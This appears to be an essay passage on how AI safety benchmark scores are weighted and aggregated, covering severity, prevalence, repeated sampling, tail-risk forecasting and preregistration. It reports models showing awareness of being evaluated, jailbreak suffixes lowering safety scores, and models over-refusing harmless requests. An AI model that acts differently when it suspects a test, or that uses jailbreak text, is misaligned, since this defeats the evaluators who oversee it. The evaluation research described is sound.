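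Even replayed tasks can look like tests to a model. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Excluding the tasks where either model showed such awareness gave a similar result, with 57% fewer severe flags for Astra, but this check can't detect unstated awareness. The problem may be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as reporting more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

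A forecast from representative use has the advantage that anyone with access to the later traffic can check it, provided the method stays the same. OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation in the meantime. A developer can avoid this by keeping the old simulation and its graders until it has used them to score the released model.

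## Safety scores for rare and severe failures

A failure rate counts all failures equally, so a chatbot's insult counts as much as its usable help with a weapon. To compare systems by the harm they cause, an evaluator can use the expected-cost score from the section on squaring, with each condition's severity (the average harm from one failure there) as the cost. The score is then the expected harm per request, and each condition's weight is proportional to its share of use times its severity. In the invented example below, severe hazards are rare, but a failure on one does 1,000 times as much harm as a failure on a mild hazard.

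| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, mild hazards (99% of requests, severity 1) | 2% | 0.5% |
| Failure rate, severe hazards (1% of requests, severity 1,000) | 1% | 2% |
| Equal weighting | 1.5% | **1.25%** |
| Use-frequency weighting | 1.99% | **0.515%** |
| Expected harm per request | **0.120** | 0.205 |

Q has the lower failure rate under both kinds of weighting, but P has the lower expected harm. P's is 0.99 × 0.02 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.020 + 0.100 = 0.120, and Q's is 0.005 + 0.200 = 0.205. Severe failures are 4% of Q's failures but account for 98% of its expected harm. Weighting each condition by its share times its severity gives the severe condition 10/10.99, or 91%, of the total weight.

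Q leads by 1.5 points on mild hazards and trails by 1 point on severe ones. The two systems therefore tie when the ratio of severe to mild requests, multiplied by the severity, equals 1.5. They tie at a severity of 148.5 if severe hazards are 1% of requests, and at a severity of 1,000 if they are 0.15%. Overestimating the severity tenfold has the same effect on the ranking as overestimating that ratio tenfold.

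### Who sets the severities

Most safety benchmarks don't weight failures by severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166, or 79%, rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels, for example by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 use their creators' judgment or labels from a language model, or give no reason.

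Many graded scales run from 1 to 5, and Yu and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether each step stands for the same increase in harm. This matters if someone uses the grades as weights, because a severe failure can then count at most five times as much as a mild one. P ranks first only if that ratio is at least 148.5, which no assignment of grades from 1 to 5 can reach.

The severity of a failure is uncertain even when courts have awarded damages for it. Yu and colleagues estimate that copyright violations might cost a chatbot platform with 1,000 daily users roughly $10,000 a year. They multiply 3.65 million requests a year by the share of conversations that use jailbreak prompts (about 1%), the failure rate on those prompts (about 1%), the share of alleged infringements that reach court (about 1 in 1,000), and a typical damages award of $31,591. The awards come from 202 US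 cases, and the range within two standard deviations of the center (on a logarithmic scale) runs from $345 to $2.9 million.

The estimate probably understates the expected cost, because it uses the center of the awards on that logarithmic scale instead of their plain mean, which a few huge awards pull upward. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution, their mean is about 13 times the typical award, and the annual cost exceeds $100,000. Evaluators have even less evidence for harms without court records. People also disagree about what counts as harmful. In a study that Yu and colleagues describe, men rated the same chatbot replies as less toxic than women did.

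The average severity of a failure can also differ between conditions, which a pass/fail rate doesn't show. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) tested 18 models on 879 harmful prompts, in English and Bengali, and scored the replies by a loose and a strict criterion. Prompts about self-harm had the lowest failure rate of any category by the loose criterion (40.9%, compared with 53.6% overall) but the highest by the strict one (25.9%, compared with 14.7% overall). Models tended either to refuse these requests or to answer them in full. If every strict failure is also a loose one, the average harm for self-harm prompts rises above the overall average once a full answer (a strict failure) counts about 2.1 times as much as a partial one (a failure by the loose criterion only).

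If one system's failures in a category are mostly full answers and another's are mostly partial, a single severity score for the category will be inaccurate for both. Grading each reply for severity avoids this, but the evaluator still has to decide how much worse a full answer is than a partial one.

### Adding prevalence and severity to real scores

Yu and colleagues also weight a safety score by real use. They take refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and multiply each model's failure rate in a category by that category's share of requests in WildChat, the public collection of conversations described in the last section. The table uses their figures for two older models. The last two rows can be calculated from the others.

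| | Share of requests | Claude 3 Opus, refused | Llama 3 8B, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | **97.8%** | 90.0% |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | **91.0%** | 82.2% |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 68.8% | **80.2%** |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | **82.8%** | 79.3% |
| Failure rate, equal weighting | | **14.9%** | 17.1% |
| Failures per 100 requests of any kind | | 2.00 | **1.37** |

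Opus refuses more often in three of the four categories and ranks higher under equal weighting. But Llama refuses more often on sexual content, which makes up 86% of the requests in these categories, so it has fewer expected failures in use. Yu and colleagues write that their adjustment preserves model rankings, which is true within each category because the adjustment multiplies both models' failure rates by the same number, but not true of the total.

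Weighting failures by severity can reverse the ranking again. Opus has the lower expected harm if a failure in any of the other three categories does more than about 15 times as much harm as a failure on sexual content. That ratio would seem modest to someone comparing an explicit story with encouragement of suicide, but the operator of a service for schoolchildren might disagree.

These totals are rough. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat's users are not typical of all chatbot users. Benchmark prompts may also be much harder than ordinary requests in the same category, as OpenAI's difficult prompts were. Multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by prevalence assumes that a model fails equally often on benchmark prompts and ordinary requests, or at least that the ratio between the two failure rates is the same for every model and category.

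### What current safety scores average

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024), a public leaderboard from Stanford, calculates a model's overall score as the unweighted mean of its results on five benchmarks, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, including some about chemical weapons and misinformation. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt requests about self-harm, physical harm and child sexual abuse. BBQ tests for social bias with 58,492 questions. AnthropicRedTeam uses conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, and XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests and whether it answers harmful ones.

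The five benchmarks therefore have equal weight, regardless of their size or the severity of the hazards they cover. The table shows November 2025 results collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) and adds the mean of the other four benchmarks.

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Mean of five | Mean without HarmBench |
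|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | **0.98** | **1.00** | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | **0.98** | **0.98** |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | **1.00** | **0.99** | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | **0.98** |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | **1.00** | **0.99** | 0.91 | **0.98** |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
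| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

HarmBench largely determines the ranking. Its scores span 58 points, compared with at most 8 on any other benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best score on two of the five benchmarks but trails GPT-5 by 7 points overall, entirely because of HarmBench. Without HarmBench, the top three models are practically tied.

SimpleSafetyTests arguably covers the most severe hazards of the five, but it has little effect on the ranking because nearly every model does well on it. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* page, which covers 81 models, marks the benchmark as saturated. But a perfect score on 100 prompts is weak evidence about rare failures. If the prompts were a random sample of such requests, a model with a true failure rate of 3% would still pass all 100 about one time in twenty. An evaluator would need about 1,200 prompts per system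 for the difference between P and Q on severe hazards, 1% against 2%, to be twice its standard error.

Small differences between high scores can also correspond to large differences in harm. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on AnthropicRedTeam. Their examples include scores of 0.957 and 0.999, which correspond to failure rates of 4.3% and 0.1%. A user of the first model would see 43 times as many failures on such prompts, but the difference changes a mean of five benchmarks by less than 0.01.

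Spagliardi and colleagues use item response theory to separate models near the top of the ranking. This method, which comes from educational testing, estimates how hard each prompt is and how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. The resulting scores spread the 67 models widely. But the method gives more weight to prompts that separate the models well, and a prompt about a catastrophic hazard may separate them poorly because almost all of them refuse it. The method therefore makes the ranking more precise but doesn't make it reflect severity.

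### The best model depends on the hazard

A single average would be less of a problem if safety were one general trait, so that the best model in one category was usually best in the others. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this with eight benchmarks and up to 192 models. One underlying trait explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities. Three traits, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

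Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01), so how an evaluator weights them can determine which model ranks best. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless requests that look harmful, so scores on two benchmarks of harmful requests had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on a benchmark of these harmless ones. The two kinds of score partly cancel out when averaged, and the ranking depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the evaluator chose.

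The leading model also changes between hazards on AIR-Bench, the leaderboard version of AIR 2024. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), GPT-5 averages 0.93 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages 0.90. GPT-5 leads by 17 points on system and operational risks. Claude leads by 5 points on content safety and by 2 on societal risks, and the two tie on legal and rights-related risks. Claude would lead overall if system and operational risks had less than about 12% of the total weight and the other three groups shared the rest equally.

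*Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) compares eleven models on ordinary harmful prompts and on attack prompts. On attack prompts about child safety, the best model had an unsafe rate of 9.8%, and the next best had 17.0%. The same model was unsafe on 23.4% of attack prompts about sexual content, where the lowest rate was 13.3%. Rankings also changed between ordinary and attack prompts. On manipulation, the model with the lowest unsafe rate on ordinary prompts went from 7.9% to 52.9% on attack prompts, while another model went from 9.5% to 23.5%.

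Averages can still be useful, but an evaluator who cares mainly about one severe hazard should look at the results for that hazard. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) is a partial example because it ranks models separately on standard benchmarks, adversarial prompts, multilingual prompts and compliance.

Yu and colleagues also warn that some hazards have no score. Of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed, 170 cover only risks that researchers already understand and monitor. Just five cover well-known machine-learning problems that safety tests tend to overlook, such as distribution shift.

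### How the number of attempts changes the ranking

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it on the next try. If a request has a probability p of getting a harmful answer each time, the probability of at least one harmful answer in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one model gives harmful answers half the time to 10% of harmful requests and never to the others. Another gives a harmful answer to any harmful request one time in 1,000. On a single try, the first model fails on 5% of requests and the second on 0.1%. After 1,000 tries at each request, the first model has given at least one harmful answer to 10% of the requests and the second to 63%. The ranking reverses at about 105 tries.

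*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by recording the share of 313 harmful requests, made without jailbreaks, to which each of five small models gave at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One attempt | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
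| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | **0.3%** | **17.9%** |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are tied after one attempt and 10 points apart after 10,000 samples. Angell and colleagues report that the Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than the Qwen model at first, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request. The other three models rank the same in both columns. One attempt per request could not have distinguished the models well, since 1.6% of 313 requests is only five.

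The two columns also differ in how the models chose their words. For the single attempt, each model always chose the most likely next word, whereas the 10,000 samples included random variation. Grading mistakes could also inflate the results of repeated sampling. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would find a "harmful" answer to 63% of requests even if there were none. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the grader is much more accurate than that, with a false alarm rate of at most about 1 in 50,000 if false alarms were equally likely for every reply. But they might be more common for some models or requests.

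The right column depends on the harm. A developer who wants to know how many harmful replies people will see should use the average probability per reply, which repeated attempts don't change. If the concern is someone asking repeatedly until they get one dangerous answer, the developer should score the model on many attempts. Few attackers would read 10,000 replies to the same question, but software could check them, so a safety report should state how many attempts it allows.

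Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Testing a condition with only one wording may therefore give a very misleading failure rate, no matter how many times the evaluator repeats the test.

### Forecasting the worst query

A model in use may receive billions of queries, far more than anyone can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, devised a way to forecast how dangerous the worst of many queries will be from a much smaller test. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that it produces the unwanted behavior, even if the model behaved well on the first try. They then convert p to a score,

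ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ should fall roughly in a straight line. The level that only one query in n exceeds then satisfies

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. Along this line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the line gives a probability of 0.1% for the worst query in 100 and 1% for the worst in 1,000. Then −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. Dividing 4.6 by 1.5 gives 3.07, or a probability of 4.6%, for the worst query in 10,000. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 13% for the worst in 100,000.

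Tests of the method used questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the models' untuned versions. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these results measure the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to measure than whether a reply would really help someone.

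A developer can use a forecast with a typical error of this size to see that a rare failure is likely to appear, but not to reliably rank two models whose worst queries differ in risk by less than a factor of ten. Some forecasts were also far off, since the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50.

Risk can also come from many queries that each rarely fail. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, the worst query looks very safe, yet there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful reply. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk. A single catastrophic failure may matter most for biological weapons, whereas the expected number of harmful replies is a better guide for insults.

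### When people choose the condition

Jones and colleagues' forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. But someone who wants a harmful answer has reason to look for the wording, language or topic in which a model is weakest. The share of use that falls under each condition then depends on how often the model fails there, so past conversations, including those used in deployment simulation, are a poor guide to deliberate attacks.

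Suppose harmful requests come in ten equally common wordings. System R fails on 0.5% of requests in nine of them and on 20% in the tenth, while system T fails on 3% in all ten. R's average failure rate is 2.45%, so R looks safer. But if a share m of the people who send these requests switch to each system's weakest wording, R's rate becomes

2.45(1 − m) + 20m

while T's stays at 3%. R loses its lead once m exceeds about 3%. If everyone switches, only the worst condition matters.

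Real models have weak conditions like this. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, the 18 models failed by the loose criterion on 63.3% of prompts in formal Bengali and on 45.8% in colloquial Bengali. Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models on HarmBench with and without automatically generated text meant to get past refusals. The added text lowered safety scores by 25.9% on average. GPT-4 Turbo fell from third place to sixth, and the smaller Llama 3 model rose from sixth to third. All nine models did worse with the added text, so an attacker who had it would always use it, and the ranking with the added text is the relevant one for that attacker.

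A worst-condition score should account for severity here. P and Q from the start of this section tie on failure rate alone, since each has a highest rate of 2%, but P's is on mild hazards and Q's is on severe ones. Multiplying each rate by the hazard's severity before taking the maximum gives 10 for P and 20 for Q, so P is safer by this measure too.

Chance inflates worst-condition scores, as the section on squaring showed, and evaluators who search hundreds of wordings for the worst will inflate them further unless they check the result on a fresh set of replies. The scores are also pessimistic, because many people who want harmful answers won't find the most effective wording, some can't write formal Bengali, and a developer may block an attack soon after it spreads. With enough attempts, every model that has any chance of giving a harmful answer will eventually give one, and the scores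 can no longer distinguish those models. A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score, so evaluators also have to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

One compromise is to average over a set share of the worst cases instead of taking only the single worst one. *SHARP* (2026), a framework for measuring social harm from language models, uses the average harm in the worst 5% of cases as a main score, because a plain mean can hide rare, severe failures. This score is steadier than a maximum. But if fewer than 5% of replies do any harm and the rest count as zero, the worst 5% includes every harmful reply, and the score is exactly 20 times the plain mean. P and Q both fail on less than 2% of requests, so the score would rank them in the same order as expected harm does. To focus on the severe failures, the evaluator would have to use a share much smaller than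 5%, which would require far more test cases.

For accidental failures, such as bad medical advice to someone who asked in good faith, it is reasonable to weight conditions by how often they occurred in past use, and expected harm is the natural score. For deliberate misuse, the evaluator should test the model under the worst conditions that a determined person could plausibly find, state the number of attempts, and report the result for each severe hazard separately. A developer can then set a limit for each hazard that applies even if the model's average on other tests is good.

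## Checking whether a ranking depends on the weights

Anyone who has each system's error in each condition can check how much a ranking depends on the weights, with little more than a spreadsheet. The steps are:

1. Publish the table of condition errors, with the number of test cases in each condition.
2. Look for dominance, which settles the order of two systems whatever the weights.
3. Calculate the break-even share for each pair of leading systems.
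4. Write down a plausible range for each weight, and find the best and worst margin between the leading systems within those ranges.
5. Draw many sets of weights at random and count how often each system leads.
6. Repeat the comparison with other penalties, such as squared errors. If the score uses ranks or win rates, also repeat it without some of the rivals.
7. Resample the test cases to see how much of the lead could be due to chance.

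The first three steps are already done for the X-ray systems. None of the three systems dominates another, and A and B tie when 18.75% of the images come from the newer scanner and the bedside machine combined.

### The best and worst margin

The figure of 18.75% assumes four images from the newer scanner for every one from the bedside machine, and the hospital group may be unsure of that ratio too. Suppose staff agree that next year the familiar scanner will supply 80–95% of the images, the newer scanner 4–15% and the bedside machine 1–5%. With these shares as the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, A's error minus B's is

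−3w₁ + 15w₂ + 5w₃

and A leads when this is negative. The group needs the largest and smallest values the sum can take while each weight stays in its range and the three add up to 100%. A problem like this, with a linear sum and linear limits, is called a linear program, and ordinary spreadsheet software can solve it.

This problem is easy to solve by hand. With each machine at its minimum weight, 15% is left to assign. A does worst when as much of that as possible goes to the newer scanner, where A trails by the most. The newer scanner reaches its limit after taking 11%, so the other 4% goes to the bedside machine. The weights are then 80%, 15% and 5%, and B leads by −2.4 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 0.1 points. A does best when the whole 15% goes to the familiar scanner, which gives A a lead of 2.2 points.

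B can therefore rank first, but choosing A would add at most 0.1 points of error, while choosing B could add 2.2. If the newer scanner's share can't exceed 14%, A leads under every allowed mix, so the group should find out how many of those scanners the hospitals plan to buy.

The calculation has to use the difference between the systems' errors under each mix, as with the worst-case formula in the section on squaring. Over these mixes, A's error ranges from 3.1% to 6.6% and B's from 5.3% to 6.5%. Because these ranges overlap, a reader who compared only the ranges would miss that A has the lower error under nearly all of the mixes.

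### How often each system leads

The table gives the share of randomly sampled weightings under which each system has the lowest (best) score. For the first two rows, the shares of the newer scanner and the bedside machine are drawn evenly from the group's ranges, and the familiar scanner gets the rest. For the last row, the weights are drawn evenly from all possible weights.

| | System A | System B | System C |
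|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean, group's ranges | **99.2%** | 0.8% | 0% |
| Root-mean-square score, group's ranges | 0.1% | **99.9%** | 0% |
| Weighted mean, all possible weights | 6% | **54%** | 40% |

Within the group's ranges, the top-ranked model depends almost entirely on the penalty. More precise scan counts would hardly help, so the group would do better to decide whether it has a good reason to square the errors.

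The last row draws evenly from all possible weights, which assumes that every mix of scanners is equally likely. Each scanner gets a third of the weight on average, and the familiar one gets 80% or more in only 4% of the draws. A wins only 6% of the draws, although it would make the fewest mistakes in the hospitals as described. As with equal weighting, the result also depends on which conditions are listed.

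Uniform random weights are reasonable when the evaluator has no idea which conditions will be common. Otherwise, the evaluator should center the draws on the expected mix and base their spread on how much the mix has varied in the past. Even then, "A leads in 99% of weightings" means a 99% chance that A is better only if the draws reflect the evaluator's actual uncertainty and the measured error rate for each condition is exact.

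### Random weights on single prompts

In 2024, Ailem and colleagues tested how random weights change the rankings of language models, using models that are now old. For each benchmark, they drew 100,000 sets of weights, with a separate random weight for every prompt, and ranked the models under each set. On ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, the top two models swapped places in about half of the draws. On CNN/Daily Mail, a test of summarizing news articles, pairs of models swapped places less than 0.01% of the time.

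The ANLI result sounds like strong evidence that weights matter, but it mostly reflects the size of the test. With uniform random weights on n prompts, a model with accuracy p gets a reweighted accuracy whose standard deviation is

√(p(1 − p)/(n + 1))

When the weights on n prompts are drawn at random, the standard deviation of a model's score is almost exactly the ordinary standard error of a score on n prompts. Statisticians use this procedure, called the Bayesian bootstrap, to measure sampling error. For a model with 60% accuracy on ANLI's 1,200 test prompts, the standard deviation is 1.4 points. If the top two models swap places half the time, they are practically tied on those prompts.

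Randomly weighting individual prompts also barely changes the mix of tasks. If a quarter of the 1,200 prompts involve arithmetic, their combined weight will nearly always fall between 22% and 28%, because the high and low weights cancel out. A user who needs arithmetic for most of their work would give it a weight far above that range. To test whether the mix affects the ranking, an evaluator should draw one random weight for each condition and divide it among that condition's prompts.

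The researchers' other experiment comes closer to this. They grouped prompts on which the same models tended to succeed and fail, then reweighted the prompts in three ways, which moved some models by up to five places. One method keeps a single representative prompt from each group, so every group counts equally. This changes the mix of groups, but the score then depends on very few prompts, so some of the movement may be chance. The other two methods favor prompts close to the representative or far from it, but they keep each group's total weight proportional to its size, so they change the balance only within groups.

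### Separating chance from the choice of weights

To measure sampling error, the evaluator keeps the weights fixed and resamples the test cases. Within each condition, the evaluator draws as many cases as the condition contains, with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. Each draw includes every system's result on that case. The evaluator then recalculates the margin and repeats the process a few thousand times.

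Keeping the systems' results paired matters because systems often fail on the same cases. On the earlier test set of 500, 100 and 400 X-rays, with weights that follow expected use, A leads B by 1.4 points. If their mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of that lead is 1.1 points, and A leads in about 90% of resamples. If their mistakes overlap as much as their error rates allow, the standard error is 0.7 points, and A leads in about 97%. Paired resampling reflects the actual overlap, while resampling the two systems separately would give a standard error of 1.1 points in either case.

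The evaluator also has to draw related cases together. Suppose the 400 bedside images come from 40 patients with ten images each, and a system's mistakes on two images of the same patient have a correlation of 0.3. The 400 images then give about as much information as 108 independent ones. The evaluator should therefore draw patients rather than individual images, and keep all of a patient's images together even if they came from more than one machine.

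Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, resampled this way, keeping together all the answers that different models and setups gave to the same question. The 95% interval for one setup's effect on safety was −1.2 to −0.2 points. Treating all the answers as independent would have given −1.7 to +0.2, which includes zero.

Reports should give the two kinds of uncertainty separately because they have different remedies. More test images would reduce the uncertainty about A's lead under the expected weights, but not the uncertainty about next year's mix of machines.

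### A published example

Liu and Ren (2026) check their own weights in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*. Their benchmark measures whether a language model switches from reporting expert opinion to giving its own view when a user asks for it. The main score gives 20% of the weight to changes in phrases such as "I think", 50% to changes in how many sentences express the model's own view, and 30% to how far the meaning of an answer shifts when the prompt asks for expert opinion. A bonus for consistency then raises the total.

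Liu and Ren ranked eight models again under nine other scoring rules. The same four models led and the same two came last under every rule that combined the measures. The order of the top three was less stable. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked first by the published score, but Gemma-3-27B ranked first when only the second measure counted. The top three also had overlapping intervals when the questions were resampled, so Liu and Ren don't claim a winner.

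This check can also include a break-even share, the weight at which the lead changes. Gemma beats DeepSeek on the first two measures and loses on the third, the shift in meaning. If the weights of the first two stay in a ratio of 2 to 5, DeepSeek leads only when the third has more than about 17% of the total weight. Liu and Ren say that the third measure compares the wrong pair of prompts and partly captures changes of topic. DeepSeek's first place therefore depends on giving substantial weight to the measure they trust least.

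Their intervals are also too narrow, as they acknowledge. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the intervals leave out the variation between a model's answers to the same prompt.

### A study with 384 combinations of analysis choices

Choices other than the weights can also change a result. Gringras studied how safety scores change when a model works inside a scaffold, which is software that controls how the model receives and handles a task. After publicly registering the hypotheses and methods, Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without three scaffolds, and collected 60,112 scored answers. In the "multi-agent" scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the first one's answer. In the "map-reduce" scaffold, the model splits a question into parts, answers each separately and combines the answers.

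Gringras then repeated the analysis with different choices. The main check covered 18 combinations of choices about which benchmarks or models to leave out and how to treat unreadable answers. A broader, exploratory check varied nine choices in 384 combinations. Both checks tested the effect of scaffolds, not how the models rank against one another.

Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points in the main analysis. The effect was negative and statistically significant in all 18 combinations. Of the 384 exploratory combinations, 256 included map-reduce, and the effect was negative in 249 of those. The multi-agent result was much less consistent. The main analysis showed a significant decrease of 0.8 points, but 74.2% of the exploratory combinations showed a significant improvement.

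The results for each benchmark help explain why one finding is more robust than the other. The table shows changes in the share of safe answers, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Share of questions | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 31% | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 31% | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusing only harmful requests) | 19% | −0.5 | +6.7 |
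| Sycophancy (resisting the user's opinion) | 19% | +2.1 | +0.2 |

The overall figures weight each benchmark by its number of questions. If BBQ had less than about 23% of the weight and the others kept their proportions, the multi-agent scaffold would appear to improve safety. Map-reduce would appear beneficial only if the refusal benchmarks had more than about 61% of the weight.

Ranking the models by their overall rates can also mislead, because the rates don't all cover the same benchmarks. Without a scaffold, Gemini 3 Pro has the highest overall rate, 89.6%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 85.2%. But Gemini's rate excludes sycophancy, by far the hardest of the four benchmarks, because the provider had used a different model to answer those questions. On the other three benchmarks, Opus scores about 94%.

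Some reversals have nothing to do with weights. When sycophancy questions were multiple-choice, GPT-5.2 gave acceptable answers 57% of the time and Opus 42%. When the same questions were open-ended, Opus scored 75% and GPT-5.2 60%. The two formats were also scored differently, so the models' behavior may have changed less than the scores did. Either way, reweighting the multiple-choice results could not have revealed the reversal.

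Gringras also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the models' average scores would hold up with other benchmarks and scaffolds. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), an earlier summary of the study, reported an estimate of 0.000 and treated it as proof that no overall safety score for these data could be reliable. The estimate rose after invalid records were removed, including answers from the wrong Gemini model. Five models are too few to show whether an overall score is useless or quite good, and that uncertainty is a reason not to base a decision about releasing a model on one.

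### Weights as incentives

Developers try to improve the scores that people pay attention to, so the weights also affect what they work on. Under use-frequency weights, the developer of system A gains more by removing one point of error on the familiar scanner (0.9 points of score) than by removing ten points on the newer one (0.8 points). Under equal weights, the ten-point reduction would improve the score ten times as much as the one-point reduction.

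Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, treat the choice of weights as a game. A benchmark designer announces a weight for each test item. A developer then decides how much to spend on improving each skill, knowing that progress costs money and that the resulting score is partly luck. The designer wants the weights that bring society the most benefit after subtracting the developer's costs and the burden of that risk. For a single item, the best weight is

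v = w × x/(x + rs)

Here w is the item's value to society, x is how much improvement a given amount of spending buys, s is the variance in the score due to chance, and r is how strongly the developer dislikes risk. With many items, the formula becomes v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw, where v and w are lists of weights and values. The matrix M records how easily each item can improve and which items improve together, and Σ records the noise.

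Suppose two unrelated items are equally valuable and equally noisy, with rs = 1, but the first is four times as easy to improve (x = 4, compared with x = 1). Their best weights are 0.8 and 0.5. If the scores had no noise, both weights would be 1, the full social value. In this model, difficulty lowers an item's weight only when the score is noisy, because a developer then needs a larger expected gain to justify the risk.

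Haupt and colleagues measured the value of items in OLMES, a standard set of language-model tests, by asking which kinds of work 1,500 workers wanted AI to take over or assist with. Every math question in their comparison was less valuable by this measure than at least one general-knowledge question. Fine-tuning on example answers was the way to improve that took the fewest resources for 50% of items, reinforcement learning for 35% and more pretraining for 14%. Equal weights could therefore lead developers to focus on what fine-tuning can improve. HellaSwag, a test with deliberately tempting wrong answers, was about three times as noisy as MMLU after adjusting for difficulty.

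The audit doesn't yet provide weights to adopt. The researchers ranked items separately on value, ease of improvement and noise, using models far smaller than today's leading ones. Workers' wishes also leave out other people's interests, including safety, as the researchers acknowledge.

Even with better data, the formula can give tests of rare, severe failures a low weight when the harm would be enormous, because such tests tend to be noisy and the failures may be hard to prevent. That might be sensible for steering research spending, but it would be a bad way to decide whether a finished model is safe enough to release.

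### Fixing the weights before the results

An evaluator who sees the results before setting the weights can choose weights that make a preferred model win, perhaps without meaning to. The evaluator can adjust the range of plausible weights just as easily. If the newer scanner's share is capped at 14%, a vendor could truthfully advertise that A wins under every plausible mix, but that claim would be false if the cap were 15%.

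A list of alternative weightings is convincing only if the evaluator chose it in advance or reports every weighting tried. Otherwise, the evaluator could try many weightings and report only those that produce the same ranking. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes a similar problem in experiments on AI agents. Running another version of such an experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, so researchers can easily try many and report one. Vaccaro tested whether language models' estimates drift toward a number they have just seen, using 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and analysis rules. Some combinations showed a strong drift toward the number, some showed none, and others showed a drift away from it. A researcher could even pick three models that agree and present them as a robustness check. Vaccaro argues that researchers should therefore publish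 their hypotheses and methods in advance, as many psychologists now do.

For an aggregate score, the advance plan should specify the conditions, the weights and their ranges, the penalty, and what happens to missing or unreadable answers. Vaccaro's template also includes disclosure of pilot runs. This disclosure matters for public benchmarks, where an evaluator may already know which model does well on which test.

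Researchers can still change their analysis after publishing a plan. Gringras planned 1,000 to 2,000 combinations of analysis choices, but later added a sixth model and replaced the original sycophancy questions after realizing that they tested knowledge of facts about AI. These changes may all have been improvements, and readers can judge them because the original plan is public.

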